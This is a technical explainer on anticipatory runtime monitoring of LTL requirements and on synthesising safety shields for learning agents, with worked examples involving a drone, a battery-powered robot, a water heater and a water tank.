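An automaton prepares for every possible run, although the monitor will see only one. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, avoid that preparation. Their monitor keeps a formula for what the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and rewrites it after each step. The technique is called progression. If the run continues, the main rules are

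$$X\psi \;\to\; \psi, \qquad G\psi \;\to\; \psi^{+} \wedge G\psi, \qquad F\psi \;\to\; \psi^{+} \vee F\psi,$$

$$\psi_1\,U\,\psi_2 \;\to\; \psi_2^{+} \vee (\psi_1^{+} \wedge \psi_1\,U\,\psi_2),$$

where $\psi^{+}$ is the rewritten form of $\psi$. A basic fact becomes true or false according to the current step. Take $\textit{closed}\;U\;\textit{landed}$, the rule for the drone's cargo door. After a step in the air with the door closed, the remainder is the same formula again. If the door opens in the air, the remainder is false.

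At each step the monitor rewrites the formula twice. It first assumes that the run ends here, which shows whether the requirement would hold now. It then assumes that the run continues, which gives the remainder, the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. If the requirement would fail now, the monitor passes the remainder to a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether any trace satisfies a given formula. If no trace satisfies the remainder, the violation is permanent. If the requirement would hold now, the monitor checks the negation of the remainder instead, to see whether any continuation could still violate the requirement.

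When the requirement is a long list of rules, the method also lets the monitor give a separate verdict for each one, whereas a single large automaton does not show which rule failed.

### Zero, then three

Winkler and colleagues also allow requirements about numbers. Their example is "$x$ always increases, and $x$ eventually equals 2", or

$$G(x' > x) \wedge F(x = 2),$$

where $x'$ is the value of $x$ at the next step. Suppose that the monitor reads the value 0 and then the value 3. After the 0, the remainder is

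$$(x > 0) \wedge G(x' > x) \wedge F(x = 2),$$

in which $x$ now stands for the value to come. A run that goes on to 2 satisfies it, so the requirement is currently violated but still within reach. After the 3, the remainder is

$$(x > 3) \wedge G(x' > x) \wedge F(x = 2).$$

No sequence of numbers satisfies this, because $x$ would have to fall to reach 2. The violation is permanent as soon as the 3 arrives. Yet $x$ has never failed to increase, and "eventually 2" could still come true on its own.

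An ordinary automaton misses the violation because it treats "$x$ has just increased" and "$x$ equals 2" as unrelated facts. After the 0 it is in a state that means "increasing so far, no 2 yet", and after the 3 it is still there. An arrow leads from that state to an accepting one if $x$ increases and equals 2. The next value cannot be both greater than 3 and equal to 2, but the automaton does not encode this, so the verdict remains "currently violated". If $x$ keeps rising through 4, 5 and 6, the monitor never reports a permanent violation.

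In *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, Felli, Montali and colleagues fix the automaton by adding a check to each state that tests whether the current values still allow a path to an accepting state. They derive the check by unrolling the automaton and recording, along every path, how later values relate to the current ones. For the state in question, the check is $x \le 2$. The value 0 passes and 3 fails, so the monitor now reports the violation on time.

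### Which method to build

Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on two collections of formulas without arithmetic. The first came from a 2025 competition for tools that synthesise controllers and gave 4,471 formula-trace pairs. For the second, they extracted rules that real event logs from business processes appeared to follow, joined the rules from each log into one long requirement, and monitored traces from that log against it, which gave 3,637 pairs. Each method had 180 seconds per pair, including any time spent building an automaton.

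Rewriting handled 18% more cases than automata. A combined method handled about 30% more. It starts by rewriting while a second thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton once it is ready. On cases that both automata and rewriting finished, automata were about twice as fast. All the methods gave the same verdicts.

The gap was wider on the business processes, where the automaton method finished 72% of the cases, rewriting 97% and the combined method 98%. The automaton method does poorly on long lists of rules. It spent more than 90% of its time building automata, and nearly all its timeouts happened during that step.

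The arithmetic collection was much smaller, with 36 examples from earlier tools and papers. Rewriting solved 32 of them and automata solved 19, and rewriting was faster on every example that both solved. But the set is too small to show how either method would do on an engineer's own requirements.

The time limit of three minutes per trace favours rewriting in one respect, because it doesn't account for reusing an automaton. A delivery company that checks the same rules on thousands of flights can build the automaton once, overnight if necessary, and each step then takes little more time than a table lookup. Winkler and colleagues recognise this and suggest spending more time on construction for requirements that a monitor will use repeatedly.

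They also observed, more importantly for predicting violations, that whenever automata succeeded and rewriting ran out of time, the final verdict was permanent. They suspect the cause is the satisfiability checker, because proving that no continuation exists is harder than producing one. Rewriting is therefore slowest around the verdict that a predictive monitor is meant to give. If an alarm has to come within milliseconds, that is a strong reason to prefer an automaton whenever one can be built.

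### How far anticipation can go

Even without arithmetic, the three-valued monitor can be enormous. Translating a formula of length $n$ into a Büchi automaton can produce exponentially many states, and making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential, giving on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states. For $n = 10$, that number has 309 digits. Some formulas need a monitor of doubly exponential size, and the construction already produces the smallest one, so improving the construction would not make the monitor smaller.

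Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential by skipping step 4. Their implementation stores the two smaller automata and computes the current set of states during the run, so it creates only the sets that the run reaches. This makes each step slower but saves much memory.

In the worst case, rewriting can double the length of the remainder at every step. Suitable simplification leaves only finitely many different remainders, so they eventually repeat and the monitor can reuse earlier answers. Winkler and colleagues found that the worst case rarely occurs in practice.

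Arithmetic creates a more fundamental obstacle. Felli and colleagues prove that no algorithm gives the right verdict for every requirement that compares values across steps. Such requirements can describe a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program, so a perfect monitor would have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given point. A rewriting monitor may therefore never return an answer. A designer can set a time limit after which the monitor returns "inconclusive". The monitor is then still impartial, but it no longer anticipates every inevitable outcome.

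The verdict is always computable for two large classes of requirements. The first contains requirements that compare only values from the same step. The second contains requirements that compare values across steps but do no arithmetic on them, such as "the temperature never rises and never exceeds 30 degrees". The example with 0 and 3 also belongs to the second class.

In *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*, Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues study monitors that output data streams, such as how much battery charge a robot will have to spare, as well as true or false. Perfect anticipation is in general not computable for these monitors. Their monitor works out in advance, backwards from the end of the run, which values are still possible at each step. If this calculation does not converge, a technique called widening makes it converge by replacing a lower bound that keeps falling with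 minus infinity and an upper bound that keeps rising with infinity. The monitor then allows for some impossible futures but never rules out a possible one, so it may report a violation later than it could have, but it does not raise a false alarm.

### Nothing about brakes

None of these methods warns earlier about the car at the cliff, because its requirement, $G\,\textit{ground}$, contains nothing about braking. Rewriting the formula after each step on solid ground gives the same formula. The four verdicts don't help either. Winkler and colleagues point out that a pure safety requirement is never "currently" violated, so the verdict changes directly from currently satisfied to permanently violated at the edge.

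Better sensors would not change this. Suppose the monitor also reads the distance $d$ to the edge, and the requirement is $G(d > 0)$. This requirement does not limit how $d$ can change, so the monitor cannot predict a violation from it. In the example with 0 and 3, the monitor could predict the violation because half of the requirement, "$x$ always increases", limited how $x$ could change.

An engineer could add the missing limit to the requirement as a rule that the car never loses more than 5 m/s of speed in a second. The monitor would then announce the fall early enough. But it would also report a violation whenever a car with better tyres braked harder than that, even though braking hard is what the driver ought to do. The monitor has to take in the limit separately from the requirement, because the limit describes what the car can do, not what it should do.

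## Adding a model of the environment to the monitor

Writing the braking limit into the formula as a condition does not enable the monitor to report the fall. The formula then says that *if* the car never loses more than 5 m/s of speed in a second, *then* it always stays on solid ground. A monitor for this formula doesn't treat hard braking as a violation, but it never reports the fall either. At 35 metres, the car could still satisfy the formula by braking harder than the limit. Even once the car is over the edge, a later step could break the condition and make the formula true, so the verdict stays inconclusive for ever. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* that a monitor that has an assumption only as part of its formula can never establish that the assumption holds, so it can't use it to infer anything about the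 future.

### Predictive semantics

The alternative is to leave the requirement as it is and consider fewer continuations. Leucker proposed this in 2012, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, under the name "predictive semantics". Write $M$ and $P$ again for the sets of traces that the model and the requirement allow. The verdict on a prefix $u$ is

$$[u]_M = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \forall \beta:\; u\beta \in M \Rightarrow u\beta \in P,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } \forall \beta:\; u\beta \in M \Rightarrow u\beta \notin P,\\ ? & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

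If $M$ contains every trace, the result is the ordinary three-valued monitor. If $M$ contains exactly the runs that the system can produce, the monitor must determine before the first step whether all of them satisfy the requirement. This is the model-checking problem, which often takes too much computation to solve for a whole program. Leucker therefore uses a conservative model, which contains every real run and some impossible ones. The designer can choose a coarser model, which takes less computation to analyse but gives later verdicts.

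Predictive semantics keeps every definite verdict of the ordinary monitor and adds new ones, but it requires a larger monitor. The monitor's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and it is now also exponential in the size of the model.

Zhang, Leucker and Dong published a narrower version in the same year. According to Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, this version analyses the program's code to find a sequence of events that is certain to come next, then evaluates the requirement as if those events had already happened. The code guarantees the prediction, but the monitor can look ahead along only one sequence, whereas a monitor that uses a model can reach a verdict even when the model allows infinitely many continuations.

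### A robot that has to get back to its charger

Hipler and colleagues illustrate prediction with a vacuum cleaner robot in a house with four rooms. The charger is in room 0, and the battery must not fall below 5% in any other room. In the model, the robot can only move to an adjoining room, and each step uses at least 3% of the charge. Room 3 is two moves from the charger. If the robot is there with less than 8%, it will have less than 5% when it reaches the room in between, so a violation is inevitable.

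That gives only one step of warning. For a longer one, suppose that the rooms lie along a corridor and that their numbers give the distance from the charger in moves. A robot in room $k$ needs $k-1$ moves to reach room 1, the last room where the 5% limit applies. It can get home only if its charge $c$ satisfies

$$c \ge 5 + 3(k-1).$$

Let the robot leave the charger with 41% and drive outwards, one room per step, losing exactly 3% each time.

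| Step and room | Charge | Charge needed to return | Verdict from the requirement alone | Verdict with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 17% | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 6 | 23% | 20% | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 7 | 20% | 23% | inconclusive | false |
| 12 | 5% | 38% | inconclusive | false |
| 13 | 2% | 41% | false | false |

The monitor reaches its verdict at step 13 without the model and at step 7 with it. A robot that turns round at step 7 gets only as far as room 1, where it has 2% battery left. If it had turned round at step 6, it would have reached the charger.

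An operator will also want to know how much time is left. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues describe a monitor that outputs the least and the greatest number of steps until an event. If every step uses exactly 3%, both numbers are 6 when the robot enters room 7. If a step can use more than 3%, the greatest is still 6 but the least is 1, because the next step might drain the battery.

### Four verdicts from two sets

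Leucker's definition does not cover a run that the model rules out. Suppose the robot's charge rises from 20% to 30% in the middle of the corridor. No trace in $M$ begins like that, so the conditions for "true" and "false" both hold trivially, and the monitor would have to return both.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta close this gap in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*. They treat the model as an assumption that the run may break, and they allow for sensors that report only part of what happens. Let $M(o)$ be the set of traces in the model that fit the observations $o$. The monitor then has four verdicts:

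- *True under the assumption*: $M(o)$ is not empty, and every trace in it satisfies the requirement.
- *False under the assumption*: $M(o)$ is not empty, and every trace in it violates the requirement.
- *Inconclusive*: $M(o)$ contains traces of both kinds.
- *Out-of-model*: $M(o)$ is empty. The observed run is impossible under the model.

The construction extends the one for a monitor without a model:

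1. Translate the requirement and its negation into Büchi automata.
2. Combine each automaton with the model. A state of the combination is a pair, consisting of a state that the system might be in and a state that the automaton might be in. A step is possible only if both halves of the pair can take it.
3. Strike out every pair from which no endless run of the model leads to acceptance.
4. Collect the surviving initial pairs in two sets, $R$ for the requirement and $N$ for its negation.
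5. After each observation, replace every pair with all its possible successors, and discard those that contradict the observation.
6. Read off the verdict. If only $R$ is empty, it is false. If only $N$ is empty, it is true. If neither is empty, it is inconclusive, and if both are, it is out-of-model.

The two sets can both be empty only if the monitor has a model. In the corridor, $R$ becomes empty at step 7. If the charge then jumps to 30%, $N$ becomes empty as well, and the verdict changes from false to out-of-model. A true or false verdict can change only to out-of-model, as *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* proves for systems with clocks. An out-of-model verdict is permanent.

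Cimatti and colleagues also let an operator reset the monitor after a violation, so that it evaluates the requirement from the current step. Restarting the program would do the same but erase the information the monitor had gathered about the system. A reset instead merges $R$ and $N$, which together contain every state the system might be in, and restarts only the automata. Suppose the requirement is "$p$ never occurs" and the assumption is "$p$ occurs at most once". The first $p$ makes the verdict false. If the operator then resets the monitor, the verdict becomes true, because the assumption rules out another $p$. A second $p$ would make the verdict out-of-model.

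### What the sensors leave out

Step 5 of the construction also handles variables that no sensor measures. An observation removes only the pairs that contradict it, so a hidden variable keeps every value that the model still allows. What the monitor can observe may change from step to step. At one extreme, it observes only that another step has passed.

The model makes hidden variables useful by linking them to visible ones. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta give the example of a water heater that should bring a tank to 100 degrees whenever someone switches it on. The monitor observes the switch and the temperature, but not whether the heater is running or has failed. In the model, the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is running and cools by 10 to 20 while it is not. The model also assumes that a running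 heater stops only because of a fault and that faults are permanent.

Suppose someone switches the heater on at 0 degrees, and the next two readings are 20 and 10. The drop means the heater has stopped, so it must have failed, and the tank will never reach 100. The monitor therefore reports false at the third reading, although "eventually reaches 100" is a liveness requirement that no finite observation could refute without the model. If the requirement allows only seven steps, the monitor can also use the heating rate. A tank still below 40 degrees after four steps cannot reach 100 in the remaining three, so the monitor reports false three steps before the deadline.

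A working sensor sometimes misses a reading. If the robot's battery sensor fails at step 7, the monitor still gives its verdict on time, because a robot that had 23% at step 6 has at most 20% at step 7. How much a monitor can recover depends on how it stores unknown values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows this with a monitor that adds up the last three readings of a processor's load and checks that the total is at most 15. The first reading is missing, but it must lie between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7.

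A monitor that stores only ranges has a total between 10 and 14 after the third reading. It then adds 7 and subtracts the missing value, which is somewhere between 1 and 5, and gets a range of 12 to 20. The verdict is inconclusive. A monitor that stores the missing value as a symbol $x$ gets

$$(x + 4 + 5) + 7 - x = 16,$$

which is certainly too high. The range-based monitor fails because it has forgotten that the value it subtracts is the same one that it added earlier.

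Kallwies and colleagues tested their symbolic method on recordings of two real car trips, using a specification that determines whether a trip counts as a valid emissions test. When they altered a random 20% of the readings by up to 7%, both their method and the simpler range-based method still reached the correct verdict on both trips. The symbolic method had an advantage when readings were missing, because it could use the assumption that speed and altitude change little from one reading to the next. It could then handle up to 4% missing readings, whereas neither method reached a verdict without the assumption. The monitor took an average of 25 milliseconds per reading.

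Clocks can be imprecise too. *Exploiting Assumptions* describes a conveyor belt on which a normal job takes 8 to 10 time units and a faulty one takes 7 to 9. No sensor reports the fault, and the monitor receives the time of most events only to within two units. In one run, the first job starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10, which fits both cases. The second starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18, so on its own it could be normal if it started at 10 and stopped at 18. But if the first job was normal, the second could not have started before 11 and took at most 7 time units, which is too short for a normal job. At least one of the two jobs must therefore have been faulty.

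In 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, the monitor found the fault after the second event in 93 cases, and usually fairly early. The slowest case took 77 events. A monitor without the model could not have found the fault.

### How much earlier the verdict comes

Cimatti and colleagues built their method into NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv, and tested it on a small bottling line. The line adds a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and a belt then carries the bottle to position 2. A hidden fault can make a filling fail. Any bottle at position 2 must contain both ingredients.

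In the run Cimatti and colleagues describe, the fault occurs at step 4 and the red ingredient is missing. The monitor with the model reports the violation at step 6, before the bottle has left position 0, while the monitor without the model reports it at step 10, when the bottle has reached position 2. The difference comes from one fact in the model, that a bottle which misses an ingredient never gets it later. On a longer line, the early verdict would leave time to remove the bottle before the remaining stations waste their ingredients on it. But they found this run by having a model checker search for one in which only the monitor with the model had reached a verdict, so it proves that the gain is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

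Their second test gives a better idea of that. It uses 55 requirement patterns that other researchers had distilled from more than 500 real specifications. The model was the single assumption that an event $s$ begins at most twice. For each pattern, they generated 500 random 50-step traces that obeyed this assumption and compared the monitors with and without the model.

With the assumption, 15 of the 55 monitors reached some verdicts earlier, five of them on more than 50 traces. The slides that Cimatti and colleagues presented in 2019 give exact counts for two of these five. A pattern in which $s$ has to answer a request during a certain phase had an earlier verdict on 372 of the 500 traces, and a more complicated pattern with two answers in sequence had one on 288. The assumption also made eight patterns checkable for which a monitor could otherwise never reach a verdict. One of these is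 "every $p$ is eventually followed by $s$", because any $p$ that occurs after $s$ has come and gone twice will stay unanswered.

The assumption did not help the other 40 monitors. Cimatti and colleagues concede that it may look artificial. Its mixed results are to be expected, because a fact about $s$ can lead to an earlier verdict only if the requirement depends on how often $s$ can still happen. Engineers therefore benefit more from modelling the few quantities that determine whether the requirement is met, such as charge and distance for the robot, than from describing the whole system in detail.

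*Exploiting Assumptions* measures the gain for a deadline. A system produces ten events in a fixed order, each 50 to 100 time units after the one before, and the tenth must come within 675 units of the first. Suppose that event $j$ arrives $t$ units after the first. There are $10-j$ gaps left, so the verdict is

$$\text{false if } t + 50(10-j) > 675, \qquad \text{true if } t + 100(10-j) \le 675.$$

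After the eighth event, for example, the deadline is certain to be missed if more than 575 units have passed, and certain to be met if at most 475 have. The table shows how many of 1,000 random runs had a definite verdict after each event.

| After event | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 33 |
| 8 | 0 | 204 |
| 9 | 33 | 522 |
| 10 | 490 | 1,000 |

With the model, more than half of the runs had a verdict before the last event, compared with 3% without it. Without the model, runs that met the deadline never got a verdict, because the formula also covers later repetitions of the sequence, which only the model rules out. These results depend heavily on the choice of deadline. The sequence takes between 450 and 900 units, and the deadline of 675 is exactly in the middle, where the outcome stays open longest. With a deadline of 900 or more, the model would settle the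 verdict before the first event.

### What the computation costs

For small models, the overhead is negligible. NuRV took less than a second per pattern to process all 500 traces. The time for each step depends on the size of the model and the requirement, and does not grow with the length of the run.

Timed models need more computation when many events are hidden, because the set of possible states grows until the next visible event. *Exploiting Assumptions* tested a sequence of 100 events, 40 of them hidden in two blocks of 20. The monitor took 25 microseconds per event on average and 116 at most. After 5,000 hidden events in a row, the slowest response took 32 milliseconds.

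The size of the model is a more serious limit. In a scheduling example, several jobs compete for two machines, and each extra job more than doubles the number of states. The slowest response takes 0.1 milliseconds with two jobs (14 states), 0.2 seconds with eight (5,888 states) and 1.3 seconds with nine (14,336 states). In 1.3 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 26 metres, more than half its braking distance.

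Numerical variables such as temperature make the calculation harder still, because the monitor can no longer list the possible states. It has to describe them with a formula and simplify that formula after every reading. On the water heater, the fastest method Cimatti and colleagues compared took 0.9 seconds in total to check both requirements on three readings, and another took 13 seconds. They suggest such monitors for systems that send observations rarely, such as planetary explorers. For the robot in the corridor, an engineer can avoid the problem by working out the inequality for the charge in advance, so that the monitor only has to compare two numbers at each step.

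### What an early verdict means

A violation reported as "false under the assumption" is also inevitable in reality if the model is conservative, meaning that $S \subseteq M$, where $S$ is the set of traces that the real system can produce. Every real continuation is then also in the model, so none can avoid the violation.

If the model leaves out something the system can do, the alarm may be false. Suppose the engineer forgot to model the robot's economy mode, which uses only 2% per step. At step 7 the monitor reports that the robot cannot get home. The robot switches to economy mode, turns round, passes room 1 with 8% left and reaches the charger with 6%. The first reading after the alarm is 18%, and the model allows at most 17%, so the verdict changes to out-of-model, but by then someone may already have set off to fetch the robot. A gap in the model can also make the monitor wrongly report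 "true", which is worse because people may stop watching a system that is still in danger.

Impossible behaviour in the model only delays the warning, as it did with the cautious range of braking figures for the car. Suppose that the robot really does lose 3% per step, but the engineer is unsure of the figure and chooses a lower minimum to be safe. If the robot keeps driving outwards, the warning comes at these steps:

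| Minimum loss per step in the model | Step at which the verdict becomes false | Steps before the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 6 |
| 2% | 8 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 |
| 0% | 13 | 0 |

An error of one percentage point shortens the warning by one step. If the minimum drain is zero, the model only rules out the battery recharging itself, and the monitor is no better than one without a model.

The inconclusive verdict is easier to misread, because it means only that some trace in the model still satisfies the requirement. Hipler and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the monitor to plan its route, by checking before each move whether entering the next room would make a violation inevitable. Making only moves with an inconclusive verdict would always get the robot home if every step used exactly 3%. But in their model a step uses *at least* 3%, so a robot that enters room 3 with 8% gets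 an inconclusive verdict but can then lose 4% on the way back because of a thick carpet, and break the rule in the next room. To keep the robot safe, a planner needs to know the most that a step can use, and has to choose moves that satisfy the requirement even if every step uses that much.

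## Computing a shield that keeps a safe way forward

A shield makes an agent allow for the worst case, even if the agent has not learned to. The designer computes the shield before the agent runs by solving a game between the agent and its environment.

### From locked doors to learning agents

The idea of a shield is older than the term. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a *supervisor* that determines which events may come next after each event in a factory or a communication network. The supervisor cannot make an event happen. It can forbid controllable events, such as the start of a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown of a machine.

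Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each door lets only one of the animals through. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals in separate rooms and always leave them a way back to their starting positions, the cat in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. In the least restrictive solution, if the cat leaves room 2 first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse only into rooms from which it can get back.

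Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events, and $K$ the set of sequences that the supervisor permits, including all their prefixes. A supervisor can enforce $K$ only if

$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K.$$

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the sequence extended by that event must be permitted too. A designer's list of acceptable sequences often fails this condition, but it always has a unique largest part that meets it, although that part may be empty. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, had already reduced the search for a supervisor to finding this largest part.

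The name "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that are too complex to verify in full. One example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's output and corrects it within the same step, because it cannot halt the lights or delay their signals. It changes the output as little as possible to preserve the controller's other features, such as its timing for heavy traffic. Alshiekh and colleagues later adapted the method to reinforcement learning.

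### Turning the requirement and the model into a game

The construction starts from two automata that read the same run. The requirement automaton enters an error state when the run breaks the requirement. The model automaton enters an error state of its own when the run does something that the environment model rules out. A state of the game is a pair $(q,m)$, with one half from each automaton, and the agent has to stay within the set

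$$F = \{(q,m) \mid q \text{ is not the error state, or } m \text{ is}\}.$$

The second half of this condition means that the agent wins as soon as the environment departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such states into a single "paradise state". The rule is needed because, if impossible behaviour counted against the agent, the environment could win with a move such as teleporting the car over the cliff, and the shield would have to block every action. As a result, the shield guarantees nothing once the real environment has left the model.

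The designer also has to decide who moves first in each step. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the environment sets an input $i$ and the shield sets an output $o$, each either 0 or 1. If the two differ, the game enters a state in which the next input alone determines whether a breach follows. A shield for a circuit sees $i$ before it sets $o$, so it can always match $i$ and win. If it had to set $o$ first, the environment could always choose the other value, and the shield would lose from the start. A drone has to move first, because it commits to a direction before the gust arrives. In a game for a physical agent, the environment should therefore move second.

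### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Write $\delta(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the environment replies with $e$. Let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states, those outside $F$. The computation then adds states in rounds:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\,s \mid \forall a\;\exists e:\; \delta(s,a,e) \in D_i\,\}.$$

A state joins the set exactly when every action open to the agent has at least one reply that leads into the set. The rounds continue until one adds nothing, which must happen because the game has finitely many states. The final set $D$ contains the unsafe and the dangerous states, and everything outside it is the winning region $W$.

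Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the first round with their delivery drone. Cells 5A and 5B of the grid are buildings. From cell 4A the drone can fly east into 5A or north to 4B, but in either case the wind may carry it into 5B. Both actions can end in a collision, so 4A is dangerous. In 3A, one cell further back, flying east normally takes the drone to 4A, so the shield blocks that action two moves before any collision.

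In general, the shield allows an action only if every reply keeps the game in the winning region:

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\,a \mid \forall e:\; \delta(s,a,e) \in W\,\}.$$

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, because a program has to process each move at most once. For each newly added state, the program can go through the moves that lead into it, cross off the actions those moves belong to, and add any state whose actions are all crossed off.

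The size of the game is the harder problem. Ramadge and Wonham point out that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components in a system. Designers therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The drone's shield must account for wind and buildings, but not for the temperature or the address on the package, even though the agent needs the address to do its job. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states. The software most practitioners can use is more limited. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes shields and connects them to common learning tools, but the library lists every state explicitly and so works only for small models. Users must also write the model themselves, except for a set of grid worlds for which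 the library generates it.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of the hot-water tank whose valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, depending on how much hot water people use. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy, while the environment chooses the flows within these ranges.

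In one second the level can therefore rise by up to 2 litres with the valve open, and fall by up to 1 litre with it closed. Suppose the agent opens the valve at level $\ell$. It cannot close it again for three seconds, so in the worst case the level reaches $\ell + 3 \cdot 2$. Opening is safe only if

$$\ell + 6 \le 99, \quad\text{so}\quad \ell \le 93.$$

If the agent closes the valve, the level can fall by 3 litres before it may open it again. Closing is safe only if

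$$\ell - 3 \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \ell \ge 4.$$

The backward computation finds both limits, so nobody has to think of them beforehand. Each state combines the level, in whole litres, with one of six valve conditions. The valve is open or closed, and it has to keep that setting for two more seconds, for one more, or not at all. The table lists the levels that each round adds to the dangerous states.

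| Round | Open, 2 s left | Open, 1 s left | Closed, 2 s left | Closed, 1 s left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98, 99 | 98, 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 96, 97 | none | 2 | none |
| 3 | none | none | none | none |

No level is dangerous while the valve is free to switch, because one of the two settings is always safe. Only nine of the 594 combinations of level and valve condition are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues built a game with 602 states for the tank, and they similarly report that all but a few are winning.

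The shield's rules follow from the table. Opening the valve at 94 could raise the level to 96 with two seconds still to go, which is dangerous, so the shield blocks it. At 93 the level reaches 95 at most, which is not. While the valve has to keep its setting, there is nothing to decide. Once it is free to switch, the shield leaves the agent these choices:

| Level | Valve closed | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
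| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2–3 | free choice | must stay open |
| 4–93 | free choice | free choice |
| 94–97 | must stay closed | free choice |
| 98–99 | must stay closed | must close |

A simpler safety check would look only at the next state. Suppose the valve is closed at level 97 and the agent wants to open it. After one second the level will be 99 at most, so the check allows it. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level can reach 103. The check detects the problem only at level 99, when closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open could flood the room. Looking three seconds ahead would be enough for this tank, but a designer seldom knows in advance how far ahead to look. The backward computation doesn't require that number, because it runs until nothing changes.

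As with the car on a dry road, a blocked action might have done no harm. Opening the valve at 97 could be harmless if someone is running a bath, but the shield blocks it because the model also allows for nobody using any water.

### Why the guarantee holds

A shield keeps a run safe if the run starts in the winning region. The computation did not add any state in this region to $D$, so each state has at least one action for which no reply leads into $D$. The shield therefore always has an action to offer, and every action it allows leads to another state in the winning region. The run never leaves this region, which contains no unsafe states.

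The argument holds for any agent, even one that is untrained, badly trained or malicious. It assumes that the run starts in the winning region and that the model is conservative. If the inlet can deliver 3 litres a second, the limit of 93 is wrong and the tank can overflow even with the shield on.

The shield also has to know which state the game is in, which is hard when readings arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) studies shields that receive each observation a fixed number of steps late. Such a shield may allow an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since that observation. The shield can narrow down those states by remembering its recent commands. Suppose the tank's level reading is one second old. If the valve has been open during that second, the level may be 2 litres higher than the reading, so the shield has to close the valve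 at a reading of 96 instead of 98. The limit of 93 for opening doesn't change, because the level cannot have risen while the valve was closed.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

A correct shield could keep the drone on the ground, so the shield should also restrict the agent as little as possible.

Suppose the shield blocks action $a$. Then the model allows some reply to $a$ that leads to a dangerous state, from which the environment can force a breach in finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which every reply the model allows has a positive probability. In that environment, an agent that takes $a$ risks a breach whatever it does afterwards. The environment fits the model, so a shield that let $a$ through would fail in an environment it is supposed to cover.

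This shows that no shield can block less and still be safe in every environment that fits the model. The real environment is only one of these. If the household always uses at least half a litre of water per second, opening the valve at 94 is harmless, and the shield blocks it only because the designer left that fact out of the model. Whether a shield interferes as little as possible therefore depends on the model, as does whether it is correct.

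Cano Córdoba makes the claim more precise by comparing the situations in which different shields would change what an agent does. For every agent, the shield built from the winning region intervenes only in situations where every other correct shield would too. It also never intervenes against an agent that would have been safe on its own in every environment the model allows. An earlier definition required a shield to leave alone any run that never reaches an unsafe state. Cano Córdoba gives a counterexample in which the agent enters a dangerous state but the environment happens not to exploit it. The run stays safe forever, but there was no way to predict this when the shield had to decide whether to intervene.

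A least restrictive shield need not exist for liveness requirements. Suppose the agent can choose $a$ or $b$ at each step and has to choose $a$ at least once. The shield has to force $a$ eventually, in case the agent never chooses it. But whatever step the designer picks for this, some agent would have chosen $a$ one step later without help. A shield that waits longer is therefore always less restrictive, but one that waits forever doesn't guarantee that the agent ever chooses $a$.

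### Offering a list or replacing the action

A designer can put the shield before the agent or after it. A *pre-shield*, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent the list of allowed actions before each decision. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces any disallowed action with an allowed one.

With a pre-shield, the agent makes the final choice and never tries an unsafe action. But the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer and colleagues mention that two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept one. A pre-shield can be difficult to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

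A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The designer has to choose what replaces a blocked action. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

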